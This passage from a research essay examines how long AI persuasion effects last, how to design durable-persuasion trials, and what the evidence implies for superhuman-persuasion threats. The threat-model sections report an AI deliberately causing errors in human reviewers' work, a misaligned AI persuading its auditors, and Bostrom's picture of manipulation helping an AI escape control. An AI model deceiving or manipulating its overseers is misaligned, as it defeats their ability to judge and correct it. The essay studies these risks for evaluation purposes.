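people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The SD is the spread that remains after adjusting for people's initial answers. If we assume it is 20 points on a 0–100 scale, detecting AI's immediate effect of 12.9 points takes about 38 people per group. Detecting the 1.9 points left after ten months takes about 1,740 per group.

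A trial with 38 people per group would detect an effect of 1.9 points only about 7% of the time. A nonsignificant result at follow-up would therefore be almost no evidence that the effect had faded completely.

Dropout further raises the number of people needed. In the debater trials, 69% of the people who had discussed policies (2,782 of 4,055) answered the follow-up. At that rate, a researcher who wants 1,740 people in each group at the end has to start with about 2,500 in each.

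Measuring retention precisely also takes more people than detecting that some of the effect remains. After one month, perhaps 40% of a 12.9-point effect is left. A trial can detect that remainder with about 240 people per group, but it needs about 1,850 per group to estimate the retained share to within ten percentage points.

These figures assume that everyone receives the message. In the eight-week covert trial, the chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of the people assigned to persuasion. If the conversations moved those people by 1.9 points and the rest not at all, the average effect would be 1.14 points, and detecting it would take about 4,800 people per group. So researchers will usually have to measure reach and retention in separate trials and multiply the results. This assumes that the people an ordinary chatbot reaches keep as much of the change as paid volunteers do.

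Most studies of elites can't recruit samples this large. With 100 officials per group, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more. Researchers can get more information from each official by randomising several issues per person, as Zelizer did with bills. They could argue for a position on half of the issues and use the official's answers on the rest as the comparison. This works only if persuading an official on one issue doesn't affect their answers on the others.

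### The control group, dropout and the second survey

The control group must not receive the persuasive treatment until the last survey, because views on a topic in the news can change a lot in ten months. Velez and colleagues gave one of their comparison groups the open conversation in the final survey, so that group could not serve as an untreated comparison afterwards.

Debriefing creates a similar problem. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) end each session with a video, an explanation and a quiz that participants have to complete. Researchers who may have misled people have good reason to correct them at once, but a later survey would then measure how well the correction lasted. The best solution is to test durability with accurate arguments on harmless subjects, where delaying the debriefing until the last survey does little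 damage. Tests with false claims could follow people for a few days at most, so their results would have to be combined with a decay curve from the accurate arguments.

Dropout matters more at follow-up than in the original survey because far more people are missing and the effect is far smaller. The crudest correction assumes that nobody who dropped out kept any of the change. With a 69% return rate, that would reduce an effect of 1.9 points to 1.3. Correcting for dropout is harder when one group returns more often than the other. Suppose 80% of the persuaded group and 76% of the control group come back. The persuaded group then has about 5% more returning members, and these extra people may be unusual. A method called Lee bounds calculates the effect twice, once without the 5% of persuaded returners who gave the highest answers and once without the 5% who gave the lowest.

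If answers follow a bell curve with an SD of 20 points, each removal changes the average by about 2.2 points, so an effect of 1.9 points could be anything from −0.3 to 4.1. A gap of four percentage points in return rates is enough to leave even the direction of a small lasting effect in doubt. The method also assumes that the conversation didn't make some people more willing to return and others less willing. In the debater follow-up, people who had talked to AI and those who had talked to humans returned at similar rates, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead remained under bounds of this kind.

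Participants may also guess what the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. They may remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the change look more lasting than it is. In the follow-up to the debater trials, people answered the same three questions about each issue they had discussed. It is better to hide the topic among unrelated questions, as Broockman and Kalla did in Miami. Sending the invitation from a different survey organisation would further hide the survey's link to the experiment. Researchers could also skip the immediate questions for a random half of participants. If that half shows a smaller effect months later, answering the immediate questions helped fix the new view in the other half's minds.

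### Beliefs, opposing messages and repeated conversations

A test that averages over everyone mostly measures change in weakly held beliefs. To study strong beliefs, researchers have to measure certainty, importance and stability before the conversation and recruit enough people who hold such beliefs. Recruiting only those people is cheaper. If they make up a third of a general sample, a trial needs three times as many people, or about 5,200 per group, to detect a 1.9-point effect among them.

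Retention may well be higher for strong beliefs than for weak ones, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) provides a little evidence for this. Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, most of the added warmth towards Republicans had faded, but what remained (about 0.15 SD) was strongest among the most extreme partisans. These partisans may have had more room to become warmer, and nobody measured how certain they were.

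Outside a trial, people also hear opposing arguments. After the main follow-up questions, researchers could show a random half of each group a strong opposing message and then ask the questions again, much as Broockman and Kalla did with an attack advertisement. A change that lasts a month without opposition but disappears after one counterargument would matter little in an election campaign, though it might matter more on an obscure subject that nobody else is discussing.

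To study repeated conversations, researchers should randomise the number of conversations and give every group its last one on the same day. Otherwise, people who have more conversations will usually have had their last one more recently, and researchers can't separate the effect of repetition from that of recency. Each conversation should also include new arguments, since a system that repeats itself would seem to have reached a ceiling when it had only run out of new arguments.

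Tests of lasting change should have people answer without the AI present. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), participants judged the truth of claims before, during and after help from a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot kept correcting their mistakes during the conversations, but their unaided accuracy on new claims afterwards fell steadily. Fatigue may explain part of the fall, but a test that measured people only while they had the chatbot would have missed it.

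Researchers should follow up on actions separately, by offering people a new decision that requires giving something up. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they gave people a second £1 bonus to keep or donate. Counting petition signatures months later doesn't measure retention, because a signature stays on the petition after the signer has forgotten the argument.

### When the immediate effect is what matters

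Some decisions come right after the conversation and can't be reversed. A voter who asks a chatbot how to mark her ballot may post it ten minutes later, and a man who transfers his savings to a fraudster may never recover them. If the new belief fades within a week, that does little to help either of them. In these cases, the immediate effect is the right measure, but researchers should record the decision itself, because attitudes and actions can change by very different amounts.

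Persuasion tests should generally measure the effect after the delay people would normally have before they act. For a referendum three months away, that is three months. If a bank lets customers cancel a transfer within ten days, the test should measure the effect at the end of those ten days. For op-eds, about half the original effect remained by then. Waiting periods can therefore protect people from persuasion that fades quickly, as long as they don't feel bound by what they have already agreed to.

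### What developers and regulators test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change" what they believe and do in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably lead to additional severe harm. The definition gives no size for "substantially" and no minimum duration, so it could cover a large change that vanishes overnight or a small one that lasts for years.

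Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that cross this threshold, partly because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. If the harm does build up slowly, its size depends on how long the effects last and how they accumulate, which an immediate test doesn't measure. The argument for lighter protection therefore depends on evidence that the company's published test was not designed to collect.

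Akbulut and colleagues ran that test on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated a policy, divided money between two investment funds or compared two food supplements. Some then talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, while the control group read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers gave one version of the model only the goal, and told the other to use manipulative tactics as well, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Everyone then answered again and made decisions, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

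In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked it to use such tactics and 8.8% when they didn't, but people's views changed about equally in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though that comparison was not randomised. The model was most persuasive on investments and least persuasive on supplements. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British or American test may be a poor guide to how a model affects people elsewhere.

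The test covers more kinds of decision than most persuasion trials, but it provides little evidence about lasting change or strong beliefs. The researchers measured everything in one session. They invented the funds and supplements for the study, so nobody could have held a firm view of them beforehand. They counted people who began on the opposite side as persuaded only if they crossed the middle of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 45 did not. The control group also read one-sided arguments, so the results measure only how much better the conversation worked than the cards, which could be much less than the conversation's full effect.

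Other developers differ on whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons and hacking. Fortune reported that OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company checks models for severe risks. Anthropic published a method for measuring models' persuasiveness in 2024. Akbulut and colleagues list OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, among the developers' documents that refer to manipulation. A rule against manipulating people is useful, but it doesn't measure how much a model can change their minds or how long the change lasts.

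*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an attitude-reversal test in which six leading models succeeded 82% to 99% of the time. It defines persuasion to include changing the opinions of other AI models as well as those of people. Testing on simulated people is fast and cheap, but it can't show whether a new belief would fade over months of news and conversation, because a simulated person doesn't live through them. Simulations can also misrepresent the conversation itself. In the Gemini tests, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

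The best measurements of how long persuasion lasts come from research supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute took part in the 2025 British trials, which followed people for a month, and the debater trials, which had a ten-month follow-up. These trials studied AI persuasion in general and were not checks that a company had to pass before releasing a model.

European rules mostly define manipulation by its results. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. They say the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on harmful outcomes. This approach can cover both brief and lasting influence, since one bad investment may do serious harm even if the belief behind it fades the next day. But a developer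 can't judge whether slow political influence is likely to cause significant harm without estimating how long the effect lasts, so the evidence should include that estimate whether or not a rule explicitly requires it.

### A minimum protocol

A test that claims to measure lasting persuasion should include at least the following steps.

1. Ask for people's views twice before the conversation, at least two weeks apart, and record how certain they are and how much the issue matters to them. Recruit enough people with strong beliefs to analyse them separately.
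2. Randomly assign people to an AI that argues for a position, an AI that talks about something neutral, or a human or written message making the same case. The neutral group gives the full effect, and the comparison with the human or written message shows what AI adds.
3. Measure beliefs immediately, after about ten days, after one month and after at least six months, with the topic hidden among other questions. Plan for about 1,850 people per group at the last survey.
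4. At the last survey, offer a new decision with a real cost. Then show half of each group an opposing argument and ask about the belief again.
5. Publish the effect at every survey with its interval, the return rate in each group, and results under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left.
6. Estimate reach separately, from how often the model argues for the position in ordinary use and how many users ever meet the argument.

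Steps 1 to 5 cover a single conversation. A developer whose users talk to its product every day should add groups that have repeated conversations over several weeks, with all groups finishing on the same date.

The follow-up surveys would not be very expensive. At £12 an hour, roughly what the debater trials paid their participants, a ten-minute survey costs £2 per person, or about £3,700 for 1,850 people. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a company is unlikely to delay a release six months for the last survey. It could instead measure how much of the new model's effect lasts through the first ten days, estimate later decay from an earlier model's curve, and revise its assessment when the later surveys come in. Google DeepMind's framework already allows the company to update risk assessments with information collected after release.

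A borrowed curve could be badly wrong if the new model persuades in a different way. The effects in the table range from nothing left after a week to almost everything left after two months, which is a reason to treat the curve as provisional and to set thresholds that specify a delay and an audience as well as a size. A trial can test for "at least 5 points after one month, among people who were certain of the opposite view", whereas readers of the results would have to decide for themselves what "substantially" means.

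## What the evidence means for superhuman AI persuasion as a threat

A threshold such as "at least 5 points after one month" is useful only if whoever sets it knows which harm it should warn of. People who worry about superhuman persuasion have several harms in mind, from a swing in national opinion to one official approving something she should have refused. These require very different amounts of persuasion, so evidence that one is unlikely may have no bearing on another.

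### The claims

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, the AI could use this skill to win support, escape human control and encourage the actions it wanted. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that beats debaters one at a time falls far short of his standard.

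Sam Altman predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, in a post that didn't define superhuman persuasion (quoted in Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). AI has already achieved it if the term means persuading strangers better than championship debaters can in a typed conversation. But AI has not reached the point of talking almost anyone into almost anything, since about half the people who opposed its position in the debater trials still didn't support that position afterwards.

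Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, was more specific in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She called an AI highly competent at persuasion if half the people who talked to it, knowing it might be lying, trusted it above other sources for the next few days. She also described two weaker abilities that would develop through long use. An AI companion would form an emotional bond with half its users and influence their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. An AI assistant would be so reliable on everyday matters that half its users would prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they couldn't check, and would let it filter their news.

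Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave the companion and the assistant a 30% chance each. She called these numbers "very made-up". She also thought persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, is more cautious. It concludes that in experiments AI persuades at least as well as non-experts do, but finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. It warns that manipulation could help an AI evade oversight. It also says the risks could "increase sharply" as developers train models and users come to depend on them, or could level off.

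Several of these claims are about manipulation, but most of the trials are about persuasion. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that the line may not be sharp, since a persuader can mislead people by selecting true facts. Many trials let the AI use both persuasion and manipulation, so they provide some evidence about manipulation too.

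### What each threat requires

| Threat | Change needed | How long it must last | Who must change | What the evidence does to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting mass opinion | Several points on average | Years | Millions of people | Weakens it |
| Swaying a close election | A fraction of a point in the vote | Until people vote | Thousands of voters in the right place | Weakens it without ruling it out |
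| Winning over a few decision-makers | A different decision | Until they decide | A handful of people | Leaves it mostly untouched |
| Misleading the staff who oversee an AI | A wrong judgement on one case | Until they act on it | One person or a small team | Leaves it mostly untouched |
| Dependence on a trusted assistant | A habit of relying on it | Months or years, renewed by use | From one user to millions | Leaves it mostly untouched |
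| Mobilising people who already agree | An action, but no new belief | Minutes or days | Hundreds or thousands of supporters | Strengthens it for small actions |

### Mass opinion and close elections

The evidence is strongest against the idea that a chatbot could quietly shift the views of a whole population. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades, and few conversations give the chatbot an opening for political argument. In the eight-week trial, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching as many people would have taken 11 more weeks without the economic news and prompts they added.

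A government that controls schools and news media doesn't depend on such openings. The studies of Chinese textbooks and Nazi schooling found effects that outlasted the lessons, even though the teachers had only human powers of persuasion. In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, authoritarian states use AI tutors to teach an ideology and measure which lessons work best. The chatbot trials are poor evidence against this scenario, because the state would control what people learn for years.

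An election can turn on a much smaller change. Suppose 30% of voters use a chatbot that covertly favours one candidate, half of them start out on the other side, and one in a hundred of those switches. That is the size of the covert trial's estimate for yes-or-no support, which was indistinguishable from zero. The share of all voters who switch is

0.30 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.3 percentage points. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a margin of less than 0.01 points. Velez and colleagues also say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

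The calculation probably overstates the effect, since views on basic income should be easier to change than a vote for president. A company also couldn't know far in advance which elections would be that close. It would have to bias its chatbot in many races, and risk exposure in all of them, to change the result in a few.

Rival campaigns could use AI too, and their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that power could then move to the companies that supply the models, who decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. Developers already differ on this, as the conspiracy experiments showed. Even with equal access to the same supplier's model, two campaigns would not compete fairly if the model generated good arguments for only one of them.

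### A few decision-makers

Small groups make many important decisions, and a persuader who needs only a few people has no problem of mass reach. Suppose all five members of a board oppose a proposal, and a persuader talks to each of them separately. If each conversation succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of winning at least three members is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

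The three terms are the chances of winning exactly three, four and five members. In the debater trials, human persuaders converted 24% to 34% of initial opponents, with a midpoint of 29%, and AI converted 48%. The table also shows the results if board members are only half as easy to convert as survey participants, and if two members already support the proposal, so that the persuader needs only one of the other three.

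| Chance of converting each opponent | All five opposed | Two already in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders, half the trial rate (0.145) | 2% | 37% |
| AI, half the trial rate (0.24) | 9% | 56% |
| Human persuaders, trial rate (0.29) | 15% | 64% |
| AI, trial rate (0.48) | 46% | 86% |

If all five board members start out opposed, AI is about 1.7 times as likely as a human to convert each member but three times as likely to win the vote. The result also depends heavily on how persuadable the members are. Halving AI's conversion rate cuts its chance of a majority from 46% to 9%. On a divided board, AI's advantage matters less because human persuaders would often succeed too.

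Rates are likely to be lower than in the trials, for several reasons. Many of the trials' initial opponents probably had no firm view. The debaters had voted for the policies they expected to argue most persuasively, so the issues were unusually favourable. Participants heard only one side and risked nothing by changing their minds, whereas a board member has a record to defend and colleagues who will object. Some participants may also have crossed the midpoint of the scale for reasons unrelated to the argument.

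Expertise probably helps board members resist persuasion, though not completely. Op-eds moved policy professionals about half as far as they moved the public. In the debater trials, AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Other differences favour the persuader. A board member can have many conversations with an AI before a vote, and many boards decide technical questions on which nobody has a strong view. The effect of those conversations has little time to fade if the vote is the same afternoon. The economics course also shows that judges, who are trained to weigh both sides, can change how they vote after enough credible teaching.

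These chances also depend on the assumption that members decide independently. If members always ended up agreeing with each other, the chance of a majority would rise to 29% for the human persuader and stay close to half, at 48%, for AI. But discussion could also help the opponents, since one member who spots a bad argument can warn the rest. Finding out which happens more often would require trials of AI on real boards. The trials of lobbyists suggest the answer would depend on whom members think the AI represents.

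### The people who oversee an AI

Hackenburg and colleagues write that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, might try to persuade the people who audit AI systems, among others. Trials of political persuasion provide little evidence about this threat. An auditor usually has to judge whether a particular system is safe, often without a strong belief either way, and one wrong judgement could matter even if she corrects it a week later.

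The safety report lists a more relevant experiment, in which 108 people had half an hour and a $30 incentive to complete realistic tasks with about 40,000 words of documents. An AI that tried to cause errors raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The experiment had no human comparison, so we can't tell whether a dishonest human adviser would have caused as many errors. The participants also weren't professional auditors. But the effect was large, and the AI didn't have to change anyone's strongly held beliefs to produce it.

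Real overseers have reason to be suspicious, because an AI's assurance that it is safe is no evidence if the AI would give it whether or not it was true. Auditors are therefore safer basing their decisions on evidence that the AI didn't produce or select.

Requiring every reviewer to approve a decision can also protect a company, but only if the reviewers can reach different conclusions. If an AI had a 48% chance of misleading each of three reviewers (the debater figure, used only for illustration) and their errors were independent, it would win approval from all three 11% of the time (0.48³). If all three relied on the same misleading summary, it could succeed close to 48% of the time.

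### Trusted assistants

Barnes's assistant doesn't need to win a difficult argument, and it may work even if its persuasive effect fades. As she points out, an AI doesn't have to persuade someone permanently in one conversation, as long as the person trusts it above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. In the debater trials, AI's effect faded over months in which participants had no further persuasive conversations with it. Someone who consults an assistant every day could be persuaded again before the effect fades.

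The covert trial is the closest test so far, and it gives limited reassurance. Participants who trusted the platform before the covert persuasion began shifted their views by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD among those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, and even the larger effect is small. But that chatbot was fairly new to its users and could add only brief remarks, while Barnes's assistant would have earned its users' trust over a long time and would choose what news they see.

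An AI can influence people more when it helps them with their own work. In an experiment with 1,506 participants, listed in the safety report, people wrote about social media for five minutes with suggestions from a biased AI. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Writing a view down may make it feel like one's own, though the experiment shows little about strong beliefs or whether the change lasted for months.

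Dependence could develop without anyone planning it. Barnes expected companies to train assistants on customers' reactions, which would reward the assistants for telling people what they want to hear. The flattery in the logs of delusional users fits this prediction. Such an assistant would mostly strengthen its users' existing beliefs, so experiments that measure whether people move away from a belief would miss the harm. No trial has tested a trusted assistant that people have used for years, so the evidence neither establishes this threat nor rules it out.

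### Mobilising people who already agree

The petition experiments strengthen the case that AI can get people to act, though it appears that people acted largely on views they already held. A campaign or extremist group with sympathisers could therefore benefit from AI without converting any opponents.

So far this holds only for small actions such as signing a petition. When conspiracy theorists and Chinese students changed their beliefs, this didn't clearly affect protest. But their beliefs had only just changed, and long-standing supporters might be readier to act. An experiment on more demanding action, such as giving up a Saturday to volunteer, would be harmless and much more informative than another one on petitions.

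### Whether greater skill would matter

Simon thinks attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion and that shifting an established view is even harder. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. According to the safety report, people outside experiments also have more to lose from being wrong and hear competing views. If these are the main limits, greater skill would add little to an AI's influence.

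The best reply is that the total effect depends on reach multiplied by skill. In the texting campaign that Tadepalli described, persuading one in ten of the few voters who replied would change 0.17% of the targeted votes. Persuading everyone who replied would raise that tenfold, to 1.7%, while getting every targeted voter to reply and still persuading one in ten would raise it 59-fold, to 10%. Simon is right that reach leaves more room for improvement, but a tenfold gain from skill would still be large. Skill can also increase reach, since people choose to spend time with a companion they enjoy.

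Barnes argues that our ancestors had a lot to lose from being manipulated, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate us. This resembles Mercier's argument about vigilant listeners. But those defences evolved against other people, who argue at human speed, and the debater trials suggest that the defences work poorly against an AI that makes claims faster than anyone can check.

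People might respond to superhuman persuasion by distrusting arguments altogether. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, who feared a future in which nobody could join a discussion without the risk of having their values "hijacked". It also quotes a reply that people may already treat persuasive arguments as a security risk and look at who is making them. This wariness would protect people from a hostile chatbot but not from an assistant they trusted, and it would also make them harder to reach with good arguments.

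The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* makes the strongest case for worrying about an AI that persuades only a small number of people. It argues that a few leaders or a group of unusually susceptible users could give an AI a great deal of power, which would make average effects in surveys almost irrelevant. Its main evidence is that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of whole countries with human abilities, so an AI that was only slightly better might do the same.

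The essay's author reports a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". Unlike software, people notice when something strange is happening, compare notes and push back. The historical examples are also a selected sample, since we remember the few would-be dictators who succeeded and not the many who failed with similar skills. War and economic collapse also helped those few. The author replies that an AI could wait for a crisis and make many attempts. That is possible, but each failed attempt would give people another chance to notice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, also doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a similar gain in power.

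AI's win over the debaters also doesn't show that its lead will keep growing. The lead seems to come mostly from how much text it produces, and people's reading speed will eventually limit how much that helps. Those who expect further gains can answer that the trials tested a narrow skill, since they only had strangers typing about policy for 15 minutes. Friends, doctors and partners persuade in other ways, and no trial has measured how well an AI could persuade in those ways.

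The amount of training tested so far is also small. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. The reward model in the British trials was trained on fewer than 60,000. Adding that reward model made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, so more of the same training might not achieve much. But it was trained to predict what people would say immediately after a conversation. Barnes notes that this is a poor guide to what they will believe or do later. A developer could train a model on people's answers and actions months afterwards, but that would be slow and expensive, and the trials so far give little indication of how persuasive the result would be.
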